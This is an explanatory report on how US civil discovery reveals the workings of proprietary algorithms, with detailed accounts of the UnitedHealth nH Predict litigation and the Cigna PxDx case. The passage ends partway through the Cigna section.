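# What civil lawsuits reveal about how proprietary algorithms work

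## How civil discovery works and what it can reach inside a company

Companies use algorithms to set rents, screen job applicants, price insurance and decide which medical claims to pay. An algorithm here means any program or formula that turns data about a person or a market into a score, price, prediction or recommendation. Most are proprietary, meaning the owner treats how they work as a business secret, and the people they affect have no general right to that information. A civil lawsuit, in which one party sues another for money or a court order, can give them access to it. In the stage called discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony, and a judge can punish a side that refuses.

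The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in US federal courts. The Supreme Court adopted them in December 1937, according to the US Courts page *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, and they took effect the next year. The Court noted in 1984 that most states had modeled their discovery rules on the federal ones, so discovery in those states' courts works in much the same way.

### From complaint to trial

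A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff tells the court what the defendant did and which law it broke. The complaint is normally public once filed, and newspapers often quote it, but everything in it is allegation. A plaintiff who sues over an algorithm has usually never seen it. She knows what happened to her, and perhaps what the company promised in its marketing and what reporters have found, and she infers the rest.

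The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the allegations, even if true, don't describe a violation of the law. Judges often delay discovery until they have ruled on this motion, so the plaintiff has to defeat it without the documents that would help her most. If she fails, outsiders may learn nothing from the suit. The ruling also determines which claims remain, and those claims limit what she can demand in discovery. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a case about a health insurer's prediction program, only contract-based claims had survived dismissal. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected some of the plaintiffs' discovery demands as irrelevant to those claims.

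Once discovery opens, lawyers mainly use requests for production, interrogatories and depositions. The Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the text of changes that took effect in 2015, sets out how these tools work and includes the drafting committee's explanations.

- **Request for production:** a written demand for documents, data or code. The company has 30 days to respond in writing. It must give specific reasons for any objection and state whether it is holding something back because of it. The committee added that last duty because companies would list several objections, hand over some papers anyway and leave the other side guessing.
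- **Interrogatory:** a written question that the other side must answer under oath. Each party gets 25 unless the judge allows more, so lawyers tend to spend them on things like the names of the people who built a program.
- **Deposition:** questioning of a witness under oath before trial, normally for one day of seven hours. A party can also send a company a list of topics and require it to supply a witness who will testify on its behalf.

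If the company refuses, the other side can file a motion to compel, a request that the judge order the company to hand over the material. A magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters for the trial judge, often decides the motion. The resulting orders are a good source on what discovery can reach because they are usually public even when the documents are not.

Discovery cannot produce material that no longer exists. Companies must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once they can foresee a lawsuit, and if a judge finds that a company destroyed data to keep it out of the case, the judge may tell the jury to assume the data was unfavorable to the company. But the federal rule on lost electronic data does not cover data lost before that duty arose, which could be a serious gap for software that engineers overwrite every few weeks.

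Each side then hires experts, who analyze the data, or sometimes the code, and write reports. The opposing lawyers question them. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many in the same position, and the judge must also decide whether to certify the class, which means deciding whether the group's claims belong together. Discovery on that question also produces evidence. In a suit over Amazon's "virtual try-on" feature, which let shoppers see products on their own faces, discovery before certification established that more than 160,000 people had used the feature in the relevant period, according to Maatman, Zmick and Palacios, lawyers who write on class actions. The case dates from 2021, and the trial judge certified the class in March 2024. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026) records that an appeals court upheld the decision two years later,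 in March 2026.

Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. In such a ruling, the judge can state plainly and publicly what a system does. In a case about software that handled customer-service calls, Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that Amazon "neither authenticates voices, nor processes voiceprints or any voice data", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*. An appeals court upheld Amazon's win in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer Calls* (2026). The judge's statement cleared Amazon, an example of how discovery can show that a suspicion was wrong. Most cases that get past summary judgment settle, and the rest go to trial.

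### What a party may ask for

Rule 26(b)(1) sets the outer limit. A party may demand material that is not privileged, that is relevant to a claim or defense, and that is proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality means that the value of the discovery must justify its burden, and the rule lists six factors for judging it:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
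- each side's access to the relevant information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

The material need not be admissible at trial.

Discovery must be relevant to a party's "claim or defense." Before 2015, a judge could, for good cause, allow discovery of anything relevant to the subject matter of a lawsuit, but the amendments removed that power. A plaintiff therefore cannot get access to an algorithm just by arguing that her case is about it. She has to identify something she must prove and explain how a particular document or piece of code would help. Rule 26 changed again in December 2025, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Amendments to Federal Rules* (2025), but the Minnesota court was still quoting the same test in March 2026.

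Other parts of the rule favor people who sue over algorithms. The committee that drafted the 2015 text discussed "information asymmetry", where an individual plaintiff has almost no information and the defendant has vast amounts. In such cases, according to the Federal Judicial Center's text, the burden of responding falls more heavily on the side with more information, "and properly so". The committee also warned against considering only the money at stake, since a dispute over employment practices, for example, may matter far beyond that amount.

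Courts differ slightly on who must prove what in a discovery dispute. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the party seeking the material to make a threshold showing of relevance, to prevent "fishing expeditions". The company must then show that the material is irrelevant or the burden undue. In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas put the burden on the party resisting discovery. A stock objection about proportionality is not enough in either court, and the company is usually the only party that knows what compliance would cost.

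These tests are hardest to meet for source code, the text of a program as its engineers wrote it. In the Texas case, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They wanted OpenAI's code to help show that Apple could also have built in their chatbot, Grok. OpenAI had already produced technical papers on the interfaces that connect the systems, and it had offered to drop any argument about technical infeasibility that depended on source code. The judge found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully shut Grok out. He added that even when code is relevant, a party must first try to get what it needs from less sensitive material.

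A California magistrate judge similarly denied source code discovery in June 2025, in a case about Chat, a Salesforce product that other companies build into their own software. eDiscovery Today's *Source Code Discovery Denied, Hyperlinked Documents Discovery Granted* (2025) reports that she considered documents, diagrams and testimony less burdensome ways to learn how the product worked. But she ordered Salesforce to hand over relevant internal material on Chat's functions and architecture that the company's documents linked to.

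Amazon fared worse in Illinois, where shoppers claim that Just Walk Out, the camera and sensor system that charges customers without a checkout, collects biometric identifiers without proper consent. An Amazon engineer swore that the system uses the location of a hand to track products and does not identify people by hand geometry. The court did not require the plaintiffs to rely on that statement and in March 2026 ordered Amazon to produce a limited part of the code, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon ordered to share 'limited source code' in biometric data privacy dispute*. Two months later, the magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the development branch, the copy in which engineers work on changes. The judge thought it might be relevant but found the demand disproportionate, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Won't Have to Turn Over All of Its 'Just Walk Out' Code*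 (2026).

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the code's behavior was itself the legal question in the Just Walk Out case but at most a side issue in the Texas case. This explains the Salesforce case less well, because the way Chat handled messages was central there too. Appeals courts may never resolve the inconsistency, because they rarely rule on discovery, as Endo's *Discovery Dark Matter* (2023) discusses. What a company must disclose can therefore depend on which trial-level judge hears its case.

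Foreign courts can also limit what discovery reaches. The try-on feature in the other Amazon case involved software from ModiFace, a Canadian company, and the plaintiffs asked an Ontario court to make ModiFace produce readable source code. Dino (2024) reports in *Ontario court limits enforcement of disclosure request in US privacy lawsuit against Amazon* that the court refused, calling the request overly broad, unnecessary and contrary to Canadian public policy.

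### Privilege and trade secrets

Companies often raise both of these objections, but they work differently. Privilege can allow a company to withhold material entirely. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer seeking or giving legal advice, and a related rule protects what a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. If a company's lawyers commission a test of its algorithm, the company may therefore try to withhold the results. The protection does not cover every related fact. *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a 2026 Colorado case in which the court protected litigation materials that a plaintiff had prepared with AI but still made him name the tool.

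Trade secrets get much weaker protection. In *Federal Open Market Committee of Federal Reserve System v. Merrill*, the US Supreme Court explained in 1979 that no absolute privilege covers them and that orders forbidding all disclosure are rare. More often, the judge issues a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A company that wants such protection must show that the information is confidential and competitively sensitive and that disclosure would harm the company, according to the Federal Bar Association (2019). The other side must show that it needs the information, and the judge weighs that need against the harm.

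Once a party shows that it needs a company's secret information, courts normally order the company to produce it under restrictions. In one patent case, Buergofol, which makes plastic films for lining pipes, sued a former customer and then refused to hand over papers on how it made the films. The trial judge read the papers privately and accepted that publication could hurt Buergofol, but still ordered the company to produce them, though only to the customer's outside attorney. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit let the order stand in *Buergofol GmbH v. Omega Liner Company, Inc* (2025). Secrecy does lead judges to ask harder questions about need, as the Texas ruling on OpenAI's code shows.

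### Design, objective and deployment

Asking how an algorithm works can mean asking about its design, its objective or its deployment, and each requires different evidence. Suppose a car insurer uses a program to set premiums, and a driver suspects that the program sets higher premiums for customers who are unlikely to shop around.

Design is how the program gets from inputs to output: which facts about a driver it uses, what rules or learned weights it applies to them, and what the code does. Source code, lists of inputs, training data, technical specifications and engineers' testimony all show the design. If the program learned its rules from data, an expert may learn little from the code without the numbers from training, and may have to run the program on test cases.

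The objective is what the company wanted the program to achieve. The company may have built it to predict accidents or to find the highest price each customer would tolerate, and the code does not always show which. The best evidence of the objective is in design documents, a term this report uses for internal papers on an algorithm's purpose, development, approval and expected benefits, as distinct from its code and data. These documents often reveal more about the objective than about the design. Emails, sales presentations and depositions of the managers who approved the project can supply what they leave out.

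Deployment covers who used the program, how, and under what incentives. The same software can work very differently in practice depending on whether agents can override a suggested premium without consequences or lose a bonus for doing so. Evidence of deployment includes usage logs, training manuals, performance targets, pay and discipline records, and testimony from ordinary staff. The developer may not have all of this evidence. Salesforce's customers, including the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, set up Chat for themselves and control the data.

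Judges' reluctance to order companies to produce source code therefore mostly limits what a plaintiff can learn about an algorithm's design. Evidence of the algorithm's objective and how the company deployed it is in ordinary business records, which courts have been ordering companies to produce for decades.

### The parties and the public

Discovery gives information to the parties, their lawyers and their experts. By default, the public gets none of it, because the material passes between law offices without entering the court's public file.

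The leading case began when Keith Rhinehart, the leader of a small religious group in Washington State, sued the Seattle Times and another newspaper for defamation. The papers demanded the names of his group's donors. The trial judge ordered him to provide the names but barred the papers from publishing them or using them outside the case. The papers claimed a free-speech right to print what they had learned, and in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The Court held that depositions and interrogatories are not public parts of a trial, and that discovery exists only to help the parties prepare, try or settle their dispute. The papers could still print the same facts if they got them another way.

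*Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) treats private discovery as an extension of the subpoena power of government agencies, one that deters harm and shapes how whole industries behave. Discovery may well have these effects, but judges decide each request by the needs of the case before them, so what the public learns about an algorithm is a by-product.

Facts reach the public when a party attaches documents to a motion, when a judge describes the evidence in a ruling, or when witnesses testify at trial. In *Rufer v. Abbott Laboratories*, a Washington State case, the trial judge announced that filed documents and exhibits would be presumed open, as usual, and that anyone who wanted to close them would face a heavy burden. Judges sometimes keep a filed document out of the public record by sealing it, and they can also seal their own opinions. When a federal judge in Illinois certified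 a class of Alexa users in November 2025, he sealed the opinion, and the public got only a short docket entry defining the class, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025).

Courts can deny even a party's own expert access to confidential material. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let stand a ruling that barred the plaintiffs' chosen expert, an academic, from seeing highly confidential material. He had released tools meant to disrupt the defendants' products, and the court treated him much like a competitor.

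### Other channels

Government agencies can also obtain such facts without a lawsuit by issuing a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents. Under the US Code's *Civil investigative demands*, the Justice Department can use one in a civil antitrust investigation to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have relevant information. The US Code (2011) gives the Federal Trade Commission a similar power. The Justice Department can also demand material that someone else obtained through discovery in a private suit, and its demand overrides a protective order in that suit.

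Department officials generally may not show the material to outsiders without the consent of whoever supplied it, and *15 USC 1314* exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. Congress can still get it, and the department can use it in court, which is often how the public first learns of it.

Legislative committees can subpoena companies without a plaintiff or a legal claim, and they can publish what they collect. Reporters can't compel a company to disclose anything. They interview staff, collect public records, test products from outside and receive leaked documents. An employee who leaks documents chooses which ones, and the company has no duty to supply the rest, whereas in discovery it must look for everything a valid request covers.

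Information passes between these channels, so a fact in a court ruling did not necessarily come from discovery. In the Minnesota insurance case, the magistrate judge supported part of her order with findings from a Senate subcommittee's report on the insurer's denials, published in October 2024, well over a year before the order.

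## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the order to disclose its design documents

The Minnesota insurance case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, concerns people who leave the hospital but are not well enough to go home. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. These plans can pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that gives daily nursing care or rehabilitation. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, reviews those stays and decides whether the plan should keep paying. It uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long each patient will stay.

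On November 14, 2023, the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in federal court. Lokken was getting therapy at a nursing facility when UnitedHealth stopped covering it. Living patients and other families joined the case through an amended complaint in April 2024. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict make such coverage decisions in place of doctors. They want to represent everyone who bought one of the company's Medicare Advantage plans and lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

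### What the plaintiffs knew before discovery

UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs in an interrogatory what their main allegations rested on. They answered in September 2025 and later filed the answers with Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They named articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT about UnitedHealth's use of AI to deny care after hospital stays. They also named an investigation by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and three former naviHealth employees, one of them a medical director. Their lawyers had talked to more than 150 other people who believed they had lost coverage because of nH Predict, but refused to identify them, citing attorney-client privilege. Jackie Martin, a patient whose estate is now a plaintiff, heard about the program from a social worker at his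 nursing facility.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles discovery in the case, cited the Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report for its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because UnitedHealth started using both naviHealth's reviewers and the software for its members on July 1, 2019. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate staff looked at other tools, including an "auto authorization model" and a proposed system for flagging denials that patients were likely to appeal.

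The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that they say were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials. The error rate for all denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

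The appeals don't narrow that range much, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't show that the program's estimate was wrong, since a reviewer might reverse a denial because the nursing home sent better records. Measuring the program's own errors would require UnitedHealth's data, to compare the predictions with how long patients actually needed care.

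### UnitedHealth's sworn account of the program

UnitedHealth described nH Predict under oath in February 2026, while trying to limit what it had to hand over. It filed several declarations with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The most informative is by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations.

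Druga explained that nH Predict draws only on records of earlier patients' care in skilled nursing facilities. For a new patient, it produces a report that estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient may regain, how intensive the therapy will be and how much help the patient will need at home. The report also covers the patient's risk of returning to the hospital and where similar patients went after leaving the nursing facility.

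A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses this report to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety devices. The report also helps the coordinator set the date of the next review, when the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Coordinators are not allowed to deny care. About 1,500 of them work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has roughly 122 medical directors. Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its reports to deny care and that only the medical directors issue denials, by applying Medicare's criteria.

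UnitedHealth's lawyers went further than their witness. They wrote that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to refuse a stay in advance. They cited Druga's declaration for both points, but she did not swear to either in those terms. She said that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's procedure was for staff to run an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for admission to a medical director. She did not say whether the doctors read the reports or what they did with them.

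Even if everything Druga swore is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose it estimates a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. A doctor may then look at the case two weeks earlier than she otherwise would have, and could deny coverage sooner. She would still make the decision, but how freely she made it would depend on things like how much time she had and whether anyone at naviHealth got into trouble when patients stayed longer than predicted. The plaintiffs say that the company built a process in which no doctor properly assesses the individual patient. Druga's declaration can't settle whether that is true, but internal records could help.

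### The one promise left in the case

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides state-law claims that regulate the same subjects as federal Medicare standards. The dismissed claims, which included insurance bad faith, would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. Tunheim held that only federal law governs those questions.

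Tunheim kept two claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. Both rest on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out what a member's plan provides. In it, UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could check whether the company had kept its written promise without second-guessing Medicare's rules. UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider. He refused in June 2025 but confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the terms in the Evidence of Coverage.

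In August 2025, UnitedHealth tried to use the narrowing of the case to limit discovery, asking that it be split into two stages. In the first, the plaintiffs could explore only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions about the named plaintiffs' nursing care. UnitedHealth would then seek summary judgment, and all other discovery would wait. If UnitedHealth had won summary judgment, the plaintiffs might never have seen any documents about why the company wanted the program.

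Elkins denied the request at a hearing on September 4 and confirmed the denial four days later in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, reports that she found two stages would cause delay, duplicate work, and disputes over which stage each document belonged to. UnitedHealth later said it had never meant to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, but Elkins quoted that limit from the company's motion.

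### The order of March 9, 2026

The parties kept arguing about the scope of discovery. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), which covered ten requests for production and four interrogatories. UnitedHealth asked the court to deny the entire motion. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Elkins sorted the requests into seven categories and gave each side part of what it wanted.

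Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce policy documents going back to January 2017. The company had refused to search for anything from before July 2019 because it was not yet using nH Predict for its members. Elkins reasoned that the earlier documents could show whether the company changed its policies, training or bonuses when it started using nH Predict, and that such a change could be circumstantial evidence of what the program was for.

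In the first category, policies and procedures, UnitedHealth must produce its policies for judging claims at skilled nursing facilities, its training materials, and all documents and messages that discuss or analyze nH Predict. Elkins refused a request about compliance with generally accepted medical standards as too broad. She also refused documents about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, because Druga had sworn that naviHealth doesn't use the program there and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict her. A company's sworn statement can prevent discovery on a whole subject, and the plaintiffs may be unable to challenge it without the documents they are asking for. UnitedHealth also cited its records in this case. One plaintiff's complaint described a refused request for rehabilitation care, but the company said its records showed that naviHealth had approved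 it.

The plaintiffs also wanted to learn how nH Predict was developed and how it works, what its developers were trying to achieve, what benefits UnitedHealth expected, and whether anyone designed it to replace doctors' decisions. Elkins granted these requests, ordering UnitedHealth to produce documents on the program's development, design, approval and use, and to name the people involved. However, UnitedHealth does not have to produce "the data, rules, source code, and medical guidelines" behind the program.

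UnitedHealth had also objected to the request for names, saying it rested on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Elkins answered that the lawsuit would decide whether nH Predict makes those decisions, so UnitedHealth couldn't refuse discovery by denying that it does.

The third category concerned money, and the plaintiffs asked for everything about a UnitedHealth subsidiary's purchase of naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth replied that seeking profit is not bad faith and that naviHealth was a multibillion-dollar business that did much besides run nH Predict. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce only the documents about buying naviHealth to address post-acute claims, or about projected savings on those claims. She denied a separate request for the companies' overall revenue and profits because those figures would not help calculate what a broken promise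 cost a member.

The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about government inquiries into its use of nH Predict or other AI tools for post-acute claims. Courts usually reject requests for whatever a company gave another investigator, which lawyers call "cloned" discovery, because they include irrelevant material, so she narrowed this one. She refused to order documents on internal investigations of other algorithms, but was less clear about internal investigations of nH Predict itself. Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, interpreted the refusal as covering only investigations unconnected to nH Predict or post-acute care. UnitedHealth may still withhold many internal investigation documents as privileged, because its lawyers direct most such investigations.

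The fifth category, staff incentives, may prove the most revealing. UnitedHealth had offered the criteria it uses to evaluate medical directors, along with documents showing that their pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. It refused to provide similar records for care coordinators, who can't deny requests. But coordinators choose when to review a stay and which cases to refer, and the plaintiffs had asked specifically about length-of-stay targets. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. She declined to extend the order to every naviHealth employee.

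These records may be less useful than the plaintiffs hope. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth, swore that personnel files do not include managers' notes and often record a dismissal only as a code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". If naviHealth fired a coordinator for letting patients stay too long, her file might not give that reason, and the plaintiffs would have to look in emails or ask her.

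UnitedHealth also has an internal AI Review Board. The company argued that violating its internal policies would not breach its contract with members. Elkins nevertheless ordered it to produce the board's reviews of nH Predict and identify who sits on the board.

The last category was the staff involved in the notices that tell patients their coverage is ending. UnitedHealth had identified only the medical directors who handled the named plaintiffs' cases and said that a full list would include thousands of people. Elkins ordered the company to supply names and contact details for the medical directors and coordinators involved in notices to a sample of 300 members of the proposed class. The company must also identify everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict. With these names, the plaintiffs can look for witnesses whom the company did not choose.

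### How the contract claim kept out the source code

Elkins addressed the source code in one sentence, saying she was "not persuaded" that it was relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had opposed the request by arguing that the code was irrelevant and burdensome to produce, so the ruling did not depend on trade secrets.

Her reasoning can be reconstructed from UnitedHealth's promise in the Evidence of Coverage that clinicians would make the decisions. The company kept that promise only if doctors made them independently, however accurate the program's predictions were. The accuracy of nH Predict therefore proves little either way, and an expert would use the data, rules and code mostly to test accuracy. The developers' goals, the projected savings and the coordinators' targets all bear on whether the program replaced the doctors' judgment.

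If the insurance bad-faith claim had survived, the plaintiffs could have argued that UnitedHealth kept using a program it knew to be unreliable. They would then have had a much better reason to ask for the data and test the predictions. Tunheim's ruling on federal Medicare law therefore greatly affected what anyone would learn about the software a year later, even though the ruling had nothing to do with software. In a suit over rent software, by contrast, Yardi had to let the other side's expert read its code.

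Still, a judge could have set the limits of disclosure differently. The plaintiffs also rely on wording in the same document that decisions would depend on "the appropriateness of care and services". If nH Predict influenced decisions, the medical guidelines behind it could help to show whether those decisions depended on appropriateness or on something else. UnitedHealth said that the plaintiffs had never explained how the code related to their contract claims. If that is right, a better explanation might have won them more disclosure.

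The plaintiffs may still get some evidence about how accurate nH Predict is. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents analyzing the program, which would include any written results of tests done at the company. But the plaintiffs' experts couldn't repeat those tests on the underlying data.

### What UnitedHealth has produced

Michelle Grant, one of UnitedHealth's lawyers, gave a sworn account of its document production up to February 4, 2026. The plaintiffs had sent their first requests in May 2025.

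| Date | Documents | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | 1,038 | 18,690 | Named plaintiffs' own case records |
| October 31, 2025 | 459 | 1,513 | Training materials and policies |
| January 26, 2026 | 4,012 | 34,731 | Files of selected employees |
| Total | 5,509 | 54,934 | |

About a third of the pages are the named plaintiffs' own records, and only 1,513 come from the set of policies and training materials. The two sides had agreed to take employee files from 16 people and to search them with 22 sets of terms. The searches found 51,448 documents, or 37,749 after UnitedHealth removed duplicates and grouped email chains, and its lawyers were still reading them. UnitedHealth said it had spent about $156,000 on the review by then, a modest sum for a company arguing about the burden of discovery.

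All of this came before the March order, which gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the rest. In early May, the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company a little longer, with the plaintiffs' agreement. The plaintiffs' lawyers should therefore have had most of the design documents since about the middle of 2026, but the public has not seen them. Outsiders have learned about nH Predict from this lawsuit mainly through the declarations that UnitedHealth filed to limit discovery, and even then the company filed one patient's review form under seal.

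### The filed-rate defense and the schedule

By the summer of 2026 the two sides were fighting about damages. The plaintiffs' main theory is that members overpaid, because they paid premiums for decisions by clinicians and got something worth less. To work out the difference, the plaintiffs asked in March 2026 for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. A bid contains the assumptions behind a plan's premium, including how much post-acute care the insurer expects members to use. The plaintiffs want to compare those assumptions with the care that members could get once naviHealth took over. UnitedHealth told them that the request covered more than 6,000 bids.

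UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from basing damages on the difference between the price a regulator approved and the price it might otherwise have approved. The company told the plaintiffs in May that it would raise this defense. On August 10, more than a year after the deadline for such changes, it asked the court for permission to add the defense in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about the overpayment theory since 2023. They also accused it of trying to make them consent to the new defense before it would produce bid documents.

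Elkins sided with UnitedHealth on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that she would issue no written order, so her reasons are not in the public file unless someone obtains the transcript. The company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

If the defense succeeds, it could eliminate the plaintiffs' main measure of damages, though they also seek compensation for the broken promises themselves. Meanwhile, it may expand discovery, because the plaintiffs argue that they now need to know what UnitedHealth told CMS about naviHealth and nH Predict, and what CMS reviewed. They cite *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, an earlier case in which the same court declined to apply the doctrine to practices that an insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. UnitedHealth had already offered to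 produce some of its disclosures to CMS about the program, but the plaintiffs now have a stronger reason to seek the rest.

The new defense also delayed the case again. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the plaintiffs until September 18, 2026, to ask for class certification. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, moved that deadline to December 31. It also set fact discovery to end in March 2027 and the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after the complaint. At the September hearing, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts' evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the later steps. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order dated September 18, so the dates set in May have probably changed. As of September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether UnitedHealth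 broke its promise. Two patients who were still suing in their own names in February, Carol Clemens and William Hull, had died by September, and representatives of their estates had replaced them.

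## Cigna's PxDx and the limits set by protective orders

UnitedHealth and its members fought over which documents the company had to produce. The plaintiffs' lawyers in a similar case against Cigna, another large US health insurer, already have far more material. Cigna had given them nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). But a protective order stops the lawyers from showing outsiders anything Cigna has validly marked confidential.

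*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in a California federal court in July 2023, four months after a news article about PxDx, Cigna's claims-review system. Most of what the public knows about PxDx comes from that article and Cigna's replies to it.

### What reporters found

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". A medical bill carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and its software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who can sign off on a denial. The patient has already had the test or treatment by then, so she may get a bill for it.

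In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how those denials worked, using internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

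The documents and interviews also revealed why Cigna wanted the system. Former executives said that reviewing and denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. PxDx made denials cheap, and in 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that it would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it used to pay, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test. In another internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

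Cigna responded in a public statement that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and in-network doctors shouldn't bill the patient for it. None of this contradicts ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, Cigna would have checked about 5 million claims in those two months, which is possible for a company with 18 million members. Cigna does dispute the 1.2-second figure, and its lawyers told the court in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that discovery would show it to be inaccurate.

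Cigna (2025) also denied in its formal answer to the complaint that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A list of matching codes is about as simple as a program gets, but it still turns patient data into a recommendation. An expert would probably learn little from reading the code. The useful evidence is about who drew up the list, what savings they expected, and what the doctors looked at before they signed.

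### The claims that survived

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs because they could not show that Cigna had used the system on their bills (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and that it had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but they had no evidence. As in the UnitedHealth case, a sworn statement from the company settled a factual question before the plaintiffs could look at its records.

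Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because nobody had identified a term in a plan that entitled them to payment. Two claims survived:

- **Breach of fiduciary duty:** the plaintiffs allege that their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, lets them sue over a broken plan term. Cigna replied that doctors did make the decisions, but Drozd rejected a reading that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".
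- **Unfair competition:** a California statute allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

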